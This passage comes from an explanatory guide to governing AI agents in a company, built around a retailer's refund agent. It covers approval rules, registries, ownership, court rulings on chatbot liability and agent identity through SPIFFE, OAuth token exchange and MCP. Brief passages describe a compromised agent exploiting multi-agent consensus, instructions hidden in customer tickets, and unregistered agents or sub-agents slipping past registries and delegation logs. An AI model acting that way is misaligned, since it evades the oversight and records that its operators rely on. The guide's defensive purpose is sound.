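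System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes they accept approval by several agents, and for high stakes they want a person to approve as well. Approval by agents looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because the agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms and that false outputs can spread from one agent to the next. Agents built on the same model might also make the same mistake.

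### Only low-risk tasks?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give their most restrictive advice in the introduction, where they write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that nobody should give agents broad or unrestricted access, and that simplifying or abolishing some repetitive work might be better than handing it to an agent.

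Organisations already use agents for work well beyond the low-risk tasks the introduction recommends. In the same introduction, the agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 40% of organisations had agents in production. That figure doesn't show how sensitive the work was, but the agencies' own examples include agents that approve payments, handle refunds and patch company devices. If agents did only low-risk work, there would be little need for much of the agencies' other advice, such as requiring special credentials for privileged actions and a person's approval for high-impact ones.

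One way to reconcile the two is to treat low-risk work as a starting point. The guidance's conclusion supports this by recommending that organisations deploy agents incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks. Elsewhere, the agencies describe widening an agent's access as evaluations justify it. But they wrote "only", so an organisation that lets an agent make payments is departing from their advice as it stands. It can do so openly by recording who accepted the risk, for which actions and with what limits. The £200 threshold makes each of the retailer's refunds fairly low-risk, but it doesn't limit the total paid out in a day or address the sensitivity of customers' data.

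### NIST's questions and its unfinished overlays

The six agencies recommend cryptographic identities and reliable logs much as if the methods were settled, but Booth and colleagues treat many of the same matters as open questions in the draft NIST paper of February 2026. They ask what information an agent's identity must contain, and whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an organisation should issue, update and revoke the agent's keys.

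The paper raises questions about authorisation that a list of permissions could not settle. It asks whether an agent's permissions should change automatically when it gains a new tool. It also asks how sensitive a result is when the agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user may see it. Dana might be entitled to read a customer's orders and complaints separately, but a summary that joined them across thousands of customers would reveal much more. Other questions are how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to bind its identity to that of the person who approves its work. On auditing, the paper asks how to make logs of actions and intent tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to tie an action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

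NIST's proposed project would cover agents inside an organisation, including those that help staff, respond to security data or develop software. It would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's shopping agent that contacts the retailer directly. NIST is considering established standards, including OAuth, which lets one program grant another limited access, and SPIFFE, a framework for issuing workload identities.

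Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. Booth and colleagues intended to use them to decide the scope and feasibility of a demonstration with commercial products, which would eventually lead to a practice guide. The concept paper sets no requirements, but its questions make a good checklist for interviewing a supplier.

A separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is meant to adapt the institute's large catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. Two of the five proposed overlays are for agents, one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. Both were still listed as proposed when the project page was updated on 20 October 2026. The page offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but the outline is for predictive AI. The October update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS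 because an executive order of 29 September had directed US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now, security teams can select controls from the general catalogue, but there is no finished NIST overlay for agents.

### An international principle of auditability

Scientists, AI developers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents' risks. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. The principle specifies what to record more exactly than Article 12 does: inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also calls for evidence of tampering, which Article 12 does not mention.

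Under the principle, developers should build the logging, deployers should configure and protect it, and whoever operates the orchestrator should keep the trail coherent when several agents or organisations take part. For the retailer, this would settle who should have created the common reference number that its investigator needed. The principle is advisory, like the six agencies' guidance.

### Law and advice, requirement by requirement

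Until December 2027, an organisation that wants the controls below has to write them into its own policies and contracts. After that, it will still have to do so for most ordinary business agents.

| Requirement | Law: EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Advice: Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Other advice and open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Article 26: deployers assign competent people to oversight. Article 17: providers set out staff responsibilities. No named owner for each agent | Define legal accountability and risk ownership in policy | None in the NIST paper |
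| Identity | No duty to give each agent its own identity | A distinct identity with its own keys, listed in a registry | Booth and colleagues ask what the identity should contain and how long it should last |
| Permission | Article 15: a general cybersecurity duty, with no rule on agents' permissions | Least privilege, with authorisation checked at each request | Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions are unpredictable |
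| Approval | Article 14: people can override the system. Prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification | A person's approval before any high-impact action | Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an approval to both the agent and the person |
| Record | Article 12: automatic event logs | Logs of tool use, retrieved information and messages between agents, which agents cannot alter | The Singapore principle: actions that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify, with evidence of tampering |
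| Retention | Articles 19 and 26: at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No period given | None in the NIST paper |
| Shutdown | Article 14: a stop button or similar. Article 26: deployers suspend a system that presents a risk | Interruption during a task, automatic limits on permissions after unexpected behaviour, and tested response procedures | Booth and colleagues ask how to revoke an agent's keys |

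## Listing every agent and naming who answers for it

Before an organisation can name an owner for each agent, it has to find the agents, including the ones nobody approved.

agent-axiom's *registry operations handbook*, an unofficial guide for practitioners, recommends keeping two lists. The inventory covers everything in the organisation that resembles an agent, experiments included. The registry covers only the agents that the organisation has recognised, classified and admitted to production. A team with only a registry tends to underestimate what is running outside it, and a team with only an inventory cannot say with confidence which agents have approval. One database can hold both lists if each entry shows whether anyone has approved the agent.

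### Where to look for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes agents that an organisation builds, agents it gets from vendors, and public agents that staff bring in themselves. No single source of evidence covers all of them.

Identity logs are a good starting point because they show which accounts sign in and which outside applications staff have allowed to act on their behalf. The security team can list these accounts and permissions, then find out which program uses each one. At the retailer, the logs would show service-account-7 but not the refund agent, so someone would still have to trace the programs that use the account.

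Cloud accounts add evidence about software the organisation runs itself. A program that uses a commercial model has to call it over the network, and the provider charges for those calls. If the marketing department's cloud bill includes model usage and the registry lists no marketing agent, the team should ask why. The usage may come from a harmless script that translates product descriptions, since many programs call a model without letting it choose any actions.

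Agents also come with software subscriptions, sometimes as a new feature in a product the organisation has used for years. Purchase records and expense claims show which products staff have, and the products' administration pages usually list the agents in them. One supplier may have several such lists. For example, judeper's *Portal Walkthrough*, a practitioner's guide to Microsoft's tools, has administrators export the agents from one portal and then open a separate registry in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

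Developers' machines are the hardest to search for agents. A coding agent on a laptop can work under the developer's own login, so the company's servers attribute its actions to the developer. Device-management software can list installed programs and look for agents' configuration files. Asking the developers takes less work, and if they trust that an honest answer won't get them into trouble, asking probably finds agents that a scan would miss.

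### What an entry should contain

In *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to give each agent a named owner who is accountable for its behaviour, performance and eventual retirement. "SME" stands for subject-matter expert, so the refund agent's owner should be someone who understands refunds, not necessarily the engineer who wrote the orchestrator. AWS also recommends documenting whether each agent is in development, pilot or production, or has been deprecated or decommissioned.

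The retailer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund tickets for online orders, up to £200 each without a person's approval |
| State | Production, since 3 August 2026 |
| Owner | Ruth Hallam, refunds manager (deputy: Tom Beck) |
| Approver | Anil Mehta, head of payments risk, 28 July 2026 |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, fixed at the release of 14 July 2026; standing instructions, version 9 |
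| Tools | Fetch ticket, fetch order, start payments sub-agent, close ticket |
| Credentials | service-account-7, shared with other programs; separate account due by 31 January 2027 |
| Data reached | Tickets, orders, customers' names and addresses, notes from earlier tickets |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions |
| Retirement date | 31 July 2027, unless the owner renews the agent |

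The credentials row records a fault and a deadline for fixing it, which is more useful than a blank. Hallam, the owner, benefits when tickets close quickly, so a different person, the approver, should decide whether the payment risk is acceptable. The payments sub-agent needs its own linked entry because it holds the tool that moves money. One entry for its design is enough, even if the orchestrator starts a thousand copies a day.

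### How agents stay off the list

Agents often go unregistered because teams are in a hurry. Saviynt's *Every AI Agent Needs an Identity* describes an engineering team that releases agents several times a week through an automated pipeline. Registering each one by hand would slow the team down, so agents reach production before the security team knows they exist. Saviynt, which sells a registry, recommends having the pipeline register each agent automatically at build time, along with its platform, model and intended owner. This works well for agents that go through the pipeline, but it misses an assistant that a clerk switches on in the ticketing software, or a trial that staff came to rely on and never formally approved.

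An agent can also gain abilities that its registry entry doesn't cover. If a registered agent only summarised tickets and an engineer then allows it to send emails, the registry still lists the agent, but the original approval doesn't cover sending emails.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise refusing access to any agent that isn't in the registry. A user whose agent is blocked will soon contact the help desk. But an unregistered agent can still get through by using an approved identity, such as service-account-7 or Dana's login. To catch it, the security team has to look for behaviour that doesn't fit the account, such as a clerk's login that opens hundreds of orders in a minute or is active through the night. A script can produce the same pattern, so the team has to talk to the account's holder about each alert.

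### Reviewing and retiring an agent

At each review, the owner confirms that the entry is accurate and that the organisation still needs the agent. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* treats an owner's inability to confirm this as itself a finding. The reviewer also compares the agent's current model, permissions, connections and behaviour with what the approver accepted. IF4IT expects some drift and considers it a problem only when nobody detects it. It recommends frequent reviews for agents with wide authority or outside contacts and far fewer for minor internal ones. It also recommends an extra review after an incident, a change of owner or a change to the agent.

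Besides switching off the model, a team retiring an agent has to find out what depends on it, stop new work from reaching it, let unfinished tasks end or cancel them, revoke its credentials and remove its permissions. AWS lists retired agents that keep running with active permissions as a common failure. This could happen to the refund agent because it shares service-account-7 with other programs. Revoking the account would stop those programs too, so an engineer in a hurry would probably leave it active. The registry should keep the agent's entry, marked as retired, because a customer may dispute a refund months after the agent has gone.

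AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* adds a check in which teams search the registry for an existing agent before they build a new one.

### Dividing the work between five parties

Hallam cannot fix most problems with the agent, though colleagues may send them all to her once the registry names her. One person should answer for the outcome, which means explaining what the agent did, putting it right with whoever it harmed, and deciding whether the agent should carry on. Several teams operate the controls, which means keeping particular safeguards working, such as the comparison with the £200 limit. Courts decide legal liability separately, based on the law and not on the retailer's registry.

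| Party | Answers for | Controls it operates | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, who gives the instruction | Choosing the right ticket and giving an honest instruction | Reports results that look wrong | Cancel her own request |
| Ruth Hallam, the owner | The agent's refunds, right and wrong | Reviews the entry and checks a sample of refunds | Lower the limit, remove a tool, pause or retire the agent |
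| Platform team | The orchestrator working as specified | Runs the orchestrator, the £200 check and the logging | Undo a faulty release |
| Security team | The access rules and the search for unregistered agents | Issues and revokes credentials, investigates incidents | Cut off the agent without the owner's consent |
| Model vendor | The service it promised in the contract | Tests new versions and gives notice of changes | Withdraw a faulty version |

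Suppose the payments service is slow, so the orchestrator retries the payment and the customer receives £360 instead of £180. The platform team fixes the retry fault. Hallam contacts the customer and decides whether the agent keeps running in the meantime. Dana is not accountable, because her instruction was proper and she could not have foreseen the second payment.

The retailer cannot assign duties to another company in its own registry, so the duties in the vendor's row must also be in the contract. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes* advises against giving the inventory to a committee with no named individual, because this spreads accountability too thinly. The same reasoning applies to each agent in the inventory, so the owner's row should name a person at the retailer, not just a working group.

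### When a court decides who is liable

Recent decisions put liability on the company that runs the AI, though they concern statements by AI systems, not payments made by them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court called the summaries an expression of Google's own business activities and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. It granted a temporary injunction and Google announced an appeal, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

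A month earlier, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm had decided a case closer to the retailer's, in a judgment the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online. A company that offers cosmetic treatments ran a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025 a user asked whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, but neither had the qualification. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material, and that nobody could have foreseen the error.

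The judges rejected all three arguments. They found that the company had enough control over the chatbot, citing how easily it fixed the fault after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The chatbot's answers therefore counted as the company's own conduct, and the company was also responsible for its contractor. The court ordered it to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as the ones held responsible, but the defendant was their company. If the company broke the order, its directors could themselves be detained.

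The ruling may be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm CMS explains that it did so because the case turned on new legal questions. The judges also left open whether a company answers for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. That matters to the retailer, because a customer who hides an instruction in a ticket is doing something similar.

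In an older Canadian case about a refund, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow this (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, explains that the airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Records of testing and review could help a company under that reasoning. They would have helped less in Hamm, where the court treated the false answers as the company's own conduct.

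The £200 limit may not protect the retailer either. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies agency law's distinction between actual authority (what the business allows its agent to do) and apparent authority (what the business leads customers to believe the agent can do). If the refund agent promised a customer £300, the customer would not know about the limit and might reasonably rely on the promise. Hallam should therefore control what the agent may promise as well as what it may pay.

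California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the fault, so a retailer and its vendor would both need good records. But the law on agents' actions remains unsettled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability for harm to consumers as wide open in June. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much like an employee who signs contracts in the company's name.

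### Does naming an owner only create someone to blame?

Even if the retailer pays, an employee may take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

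Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored problems with the filters that set off the accident.

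At the retailer, Dana is the most likely crumple zone because she is closest to the refund, especially if the agent uses her login. *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* (Slocum, 2026), an article for IBM, which sells identity software, warns that when agents reuse people's access tokens, liability shifts onto individuals who never approved the action. Naming Hallam protects Dana but could simply move the blame to another convenient person.

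The usual reply, which is right but incomplete, is that an owner must have the power to restrict or stop the agent. The operators at Three Mile Island worked in a control room they had not designed, whereas Hallam can lower the agent's refund limit or remove its payments tool before anything goes wrong. If she leaves a limit too high after repeated warnings, it is fair to hold her accountable.

But the operators did have the power to shut off the pumps, and they used it at the wrong moment because their instruments misled them. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, could have recovered from the stall. According to Elish, they faced contradictory warnings and controls that hid each pilot's actions from the other, and two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. An owner therefore also needs accurate information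 and time to use it. People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, so the power to limit in advance what an agent can do is probably more useful to Hallam than a stop button. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that organisations should use only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is, and she wrote about public blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A retailer is less likely to blame the wrong party if it waits for the investigator's findings.

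The objection holds for any owner who cannot change the agent. If Hallam needs her director's permission to lower the limit, the director should be the owner.

### Signs that ownership has failed

In the Microsoft portal that judeper describes, an empty owner field, a deleted user's name or "System Account" indicates an agent without an owner. The procedure for staff who leave should address this by having the manager transfer each agent to someone who accepts it before IT closes the account. This matters most when an agent runs under the leaver's own login, because closing the account would break the agent, so someone may quietly keep the account open.

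An owner with hundreds of agents is harder to spot, because every field is filled in. Reviewing 300 agents every quarter means 1,200 reviews a year, or about five every working day. A batch of confirmations with the same timestamp suggests that nobody read the entries. Hundreds of near-identical agents that only summarise public documents can reasonably share one entry and one yearly review. Someone who owns agents that move money needs to have few enough to know what each one does.

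An agent without a retirement date can run for years because nobody has to decide whether to keep it. The date should have a consequence. A little-used agent's credentials can expire that day. The refund agent is too heavily used for that, so if Hallam has not renewed it by 31 July 2027, her director should have a short deadline to decide before the agent loses access.

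## Giving each agent its own identity and recording on whose behalf it acts

Under the retailer's registry entry, the refund agent has to stop using service-account-7 by 31 January 2027. A separate account will show which agent called the payments service but not that Dana asked for the refund, so the retailer also has to attach her name to requests the agent makes for her.

### Four ways for an agent to log in

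An agent can log in as a person, share a service account with other programs, or use either a workload identity or a dedicated agent identity. Software usually proves its workload identity with a short-lived cryptographic credential. A dedicated agent identity is an account for one agent in the company's directory, alongside the staff accounts, and is linked to the agent's owner and purpose.

| Login | What the payments log shows | What access the agent inherits |
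|---|---|---|
| Dana's own login | "dana called refund" | Everything Dana can open, including systems unrelated to refunds |
| Shared service account | "service-account-7 called refund" | Everything that any program on the account needs |
| Workload identity | "refunds/payments called refund" | Whatever the retailer grants to that software, for every clerk it serves |
| Dedicated agent identity | "payments-sub-agent called refund", with a link to Ruth Hallam as owner | Whatever the retailer grants to that agent, for every clerk it serves |

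Only Dana's own login puts her name in the log, but it mixes the agent's work with hers.

Workload identities and dedicated agent identities work well together. The payments sub-agent can prove its workload identity to the directory, which matches it to the account that Hallam owns. If the retailer moves the agent to another cloud provider, the workload identity may change while the directory account keeps its owner and history. But both identify only software, so the log line is the same whether the request came from Dana or from another clerk.

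### How software proves its identity with SPIFFE

A program that logs in with a password needs someone to put the password on the machine, where a thief can copy it. SPIFFE, an open specification for workload identities, avoids this by relying on facts about the program that the operating system and the cloud provider can confirm. The best-known software for it is SPIRE. Following the sequence in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the payments sub-agent would get its identity like this:

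1. An engineer registers the sub-agent with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as refunds/payments within the retailer's domain, with properties that the program must have. These might be the operating-system user it runs under and the location of its file.
2. A helper program starts on the machine where the sub-agent will run. SPIRE calls this helper an agent, although it contains no AI. The helper sends the server evidence of which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud this is an identity document, which the server checks with Amazon.
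3. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and the entries that apply to its machine. The helper requests certificates for those entries, and the server signs them.
4. The sub-agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password and does not need to know its own name.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request, looks up the properties of that process and compares them with the entries.
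6. If they match, the helper hands over a signed certificate containing the name, together with a private key.
7. The sub-agent presents the certificate to the payments service. The service checks the signature against the retailer's root certificates, and the connection succeeds only if the sub-agent also holds the private key.

The keys expire quickly, and SPIRE replaces them automatically. SPIFFE can also issue the identity as a token, but its documentation recommends certificates where possible because an attacker who intercepts a token can present it as their own.

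This procedure identifies a process, so it cannot distinguish between agents that share one. In the retailer's design, the refund agent and the payments sub-agent are two loops that the same orchestrator runs. If both loops run in one process, the helper gives them the same identity. To give them separate identities, the retailer has to run the sub-agent in its own process, preferably in its own container. SPIFFE assumes this isolation but does not provide it.

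All running copies of the program share the same name, so an investigator also needs a task number to tell which run paid the £180.

### Access tokens, impersonation and delegation

OAuth, the standard for granting a program limited access, uses an authorisation server to check who is asking and issue access tokens. An access token is a short digital credential that a program sends with each request. Many tokens use a format called JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields known as claims. These claims include "sub" (subject), the person or program the token is about; "aud" (audience), the service that should accept it; "scope", the permitted kinds of action; and "exp", the time it expires.

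Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. If Dana's support system passed her token to the refund agent, the payments service would treat the agent's requests as coming from Dana.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8693 in January 2020, well before companies had agents like the retailer's. The standard describes two ways for a program to act for someone. Under impersonation, the program receives some or all of the person's rights, and any service that receives the token cannot tell the program from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the person.

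Even with impersonation, the retailer could restrict the refund agent by giving it a token in Dana's name that works once, only for refunds, and expires after a minute. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but the log would still attribute the agent's work to Dana, so the retailer needs delegation for traceability.

### The £180 refund as a token exchange

With delegation, the refund would take two token exchanges. The orchestrator can make both for the agents, so the models never need to have access to a token.

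1. Dana signs in, and the support system passes her task to the refund agent with an access token. The token's subject is Dana and its audience is the refund agent.
2. The refund agent needs the payments sub-agent. It sends the authorisation server Dana's token as the "subject token", its own credential as the "actor token", and the sub-agent's name as the audience of the token it wants.
3. The server validates both credentials and decides whether the refund agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a claim called "may_act", which names a party that may do so. The server then issues a token with Dana as the subject and the refund agent as the actor.
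4. The sub-agent receives this token with its task. It makes an exchange of its own, asking for a token that the payments service will accept and that covers only the creation of refunds.
5. The server issues the final token, and the sub-agent sends it to the payments service with the refund request.

The claims in the final token might look like this, with the times in seconds since the start of 1970:

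```json
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "iat": 1794218400,
  "exp": 1794218460,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "refund-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the payments sub-agent. The claim nested inside it identifies the earlier actor, the refund agent. The token is valid for one minute.

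It doesn't include the amount, the order or the card. The scope "refund:create" would cover a refund of £18 or £1,800, so the £200 limit has to be checked elsewhere.

If the payments service copies only the "sub" claim into its log, the entry will read "dana called refund", exactly as if the agent had used her login. The service should record the subject, the whole "act" claim, the audience, the scope and the task number, but not the token itself. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker who obtains tokens from a server's logs can make requests that look legitimate.

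If the refund agent starts work whenever a ticket arrives, no clerk has delegated anything to it. The token should then name the refund agent as its subject, and Hallam, as the agent's owner, answers for the result. Naming the clerk who last opened the ticket would record an instruction that nobody gave.

### Earlier actors may not decide access

Under RFC 8693, when a service applies its access policy, it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the nested claims "are informational only".

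Suppose the security team learns that an attacker controls the refund agent. The payments service can reject the final token because Dana has lost her permission to issue refunds, or because it doesn't accept the payments sub-agent. It isn't allowed to reject the token because the refund agent is listed as an earlier actor. The authorisation server can refuse the exchange one step earlier, when the sub-agent presents a token that still lists the refund agent as the current actor. In a longer chain, the refund agent would already be an earlier actor by the last exchange, so the safest point to block a compromised agent is its own first request for a token.

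Blocking new exchanges does not cancel tokens the server has already issued. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Revoking Dana's original token might leave the payments token working until it expires, unless the retailer's system passes revocations along. This is a good reason for token lifetimes of about a minute.

The nested names are useful but incomplete evidence of who acted. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so changing a name later would invalidate the signature. But the refund agent does not sign its own entry, so an investigator who relies on that entry is trusting the authorisation server to have recorded the earlier step correctly.

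An agent may have been involved even if its name is missing from the chain, because the standard lets each authorisation server decide whether to issue tokens that identify both parties. An agent could also hand its bearer token straight to a sub-agent, which could use it without any exchange and never appear in the chain. One remedy is to bind each token to a cryptographic key, so that a program without the key can't use it.

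### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The agent's application includes an MCP client, and an MCP server provides access to each tool or data source. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional.

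If the order system's remote MCP server uses authorisation, the refund agent's client first asks it for an order without sending a token. The server refuses and points the client to its authorisation server, ideally listing the scopes the request needs. The client opens a browser window, Dana approves the access, and the client receives a token, which it must send with every later request.

If a later action needs a wider scope, the server should refuse again and list the missing scopes. The client then asks for a new token that covers both these and the scopes it requested before. This avoids repeated approvals, but it also lets an agent's access grow over a long task without ever shrinking.

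These rules don't apply when a client runs a server on the same machine and communicates with it directly. The server instead takes its credentials from the machine's settings, often in the form of a long-lived key that a developer pasted in.

The strictest rules concern which server a token is for. A client must specify the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. A server that calls another service must not forward the token it received, and needs a separate one from that service's authorisation server. If the payments sub-agent reached the payments service through an MCP server, that server could not pass Dana's token along.

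This rule prevents a server that receives a token from reusing it elsewhere, but it can also break the record of who made a request. It does not specify whether the second token identifies Dana, the agent or only the MCP server. If the server uses its own account, the payments log will show that account for every clerk and every agent. The retailer would have to add token exchange at this point to keep the clerk's and agent's identities in the log.

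The July revision also removed sessions, so each request is now independent of the others. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should identify themselves in every request. Clients supply this information themselves, so it helps with debugging but does not prove which agent is calling.

Approving each server separately is tedious for employees and gives the security team no central control. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable in June, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. An employee logs in once and gets access to every server that an administrator has approved for their groups and roles (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). The identity provider issues a signed statement about the user, which the client exchanges for an access token. Okta was the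 first identity provider to support the extension.

For the retailer, this would put access decisions and their audit trail in one place. But access still follows Dana's groups and roles, so the outer limit on what the refund agent can reach would depend on her job rather than the agent's purpose.

The protocol's lead maintainers acknowledge the gap in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 22 August 2026). They write that authorisation is built around a person who approves access in a browser, but more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for a user who isn't present, or give narrower authority to sub-agents. They plan to support these cases with workload identities and standard token exchange, and to finish work on tokens that a client can use only by proving that it holds a particular key. A security team that buys an MCP product today should therefore ask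 how it identifies agents, because the team can't tell this from the product's compliance with the protocol.

### Delegation tokens and the IETF drafts

RFC 8693 can record that Dana delegated to the refund agent, but it leaves the terms of the delegation to each organisation. South, who also wrote the OpenID Foundation's paper on agent identity, and colleagues proposed a more explicit arrangement in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The arrangement uses three credentials. The first is the ID token that OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already uses to describe a user. The second is an agent-ID token, which describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, which links the user to the agent and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

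The delegation token would give the refund investigator a record of the grant itself, which the "act" claim lacks. She could then compare the refund with the terms of the agent's authority. That comparison is useful only if the terms are well written. Dana said "settle this ticket", and someone or something has to turn that into an order number and a maximum amount. South and colleagues suggest translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. If a language model does the translating, the retailer also has to check the translation.

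The IETF's main work on agents applies existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use workload identities and OAuth for agents and defines no new protocol. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security, so the approach has support from companies that would have to implement it. They published the third revision in July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced it on 9 September. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but doesn't make it a standard. The authors intended their version as information, not binding rules.

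*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is a smaller proposal that deals with the "act" claim itself. It notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent an actor across token types, so two products that support delegation may be unable to read each other's delegation chains. The proposal separates three things that products tend to mix up: "client_id" identifies the registered application, "sub" identifies the party that gave the authority, and "act.sub" identifies the party using it.

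The separation matters to the retailer because one orchestrator may run many agents under a single registration, so a payments log that recorded only the client would show the orchestrator for all of them. McGuinness also wants tokens to include each actor's entity type, which would help a service tell an AI agent from an ordinary program. This version of the draft, dated 30 April 2026, is an individual submission without working group backing and was due to expire on 1 November.

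The retailer can already use RFC 8693, a published standard, to produce the token for Dana's refund. The drafts matter more when products from different suppliers have to write and read the names in the same way.

### Chains that cross company boundaries

All the names in the refund token come from one authorisation server, which the retailer runs. If an outside company ran the payments service, it would have to decide whether to trust the retailer's server and work out what the names mean, since each of its customers might use "refund-agent" for a different program. Jones and colleagues therefore allow an actor's entry to include the issuer of the name as well as the name.

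The payments company may not need to know who Dana is. RFC 8693 recommends including as little personal information as possible and suggests that a pseudonym may be enough. The retailer would keep the list that connects pseudonyms to clerks. This protects Dana's privacy, but the payments company could not complete an investigation without the retailer's help.

SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST, contends that OAuth and SPIFFE do not fully cover delegation chains across organisations. SpruceID favours verifiable credentials, a technology it sells. These are signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting a central service. Its proposal to NIST is still sensible, because it asks for a demonstration that compares these credentials with ordinary OAuth delegation on security, scale and running costs. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a retailer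 with one or two outside partners can probably manage with a contract that specifies which issuers each side trusts and which claims it will log.

### One identity for a task or for life?

Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. A new identity for each task would make every run distinct, and a stolen identity would soon be useless. But it would also fill the directory with thousands of names a day, and Hallam could not easily see that the same agent had made forty similar mistakes in a month.

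SpruceID recommends giving the agent a lasting identity and short-lived permissions for each task, which seems the better default. SPIFFE already works similarly, since a workload keeps its name while its keys change. The retailer would add the task number to each token and log entry, so investigators could follow one run without the agent needing a new name each time.

Sub-agents that an orchestrator designs while it runs are harder to fit into this scheme. If the orchestrator writes new instructions for a sub-agent that will exist for thirty seconds, the sub-agent has no registered design that a lasting identity could represent. The retailer could give each sub-agent a temporary identity that records which orchestrator created it and what instructions it received. The orchestrator's owner would then be accountable for the sub-agent.

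### When the model or the instructions change

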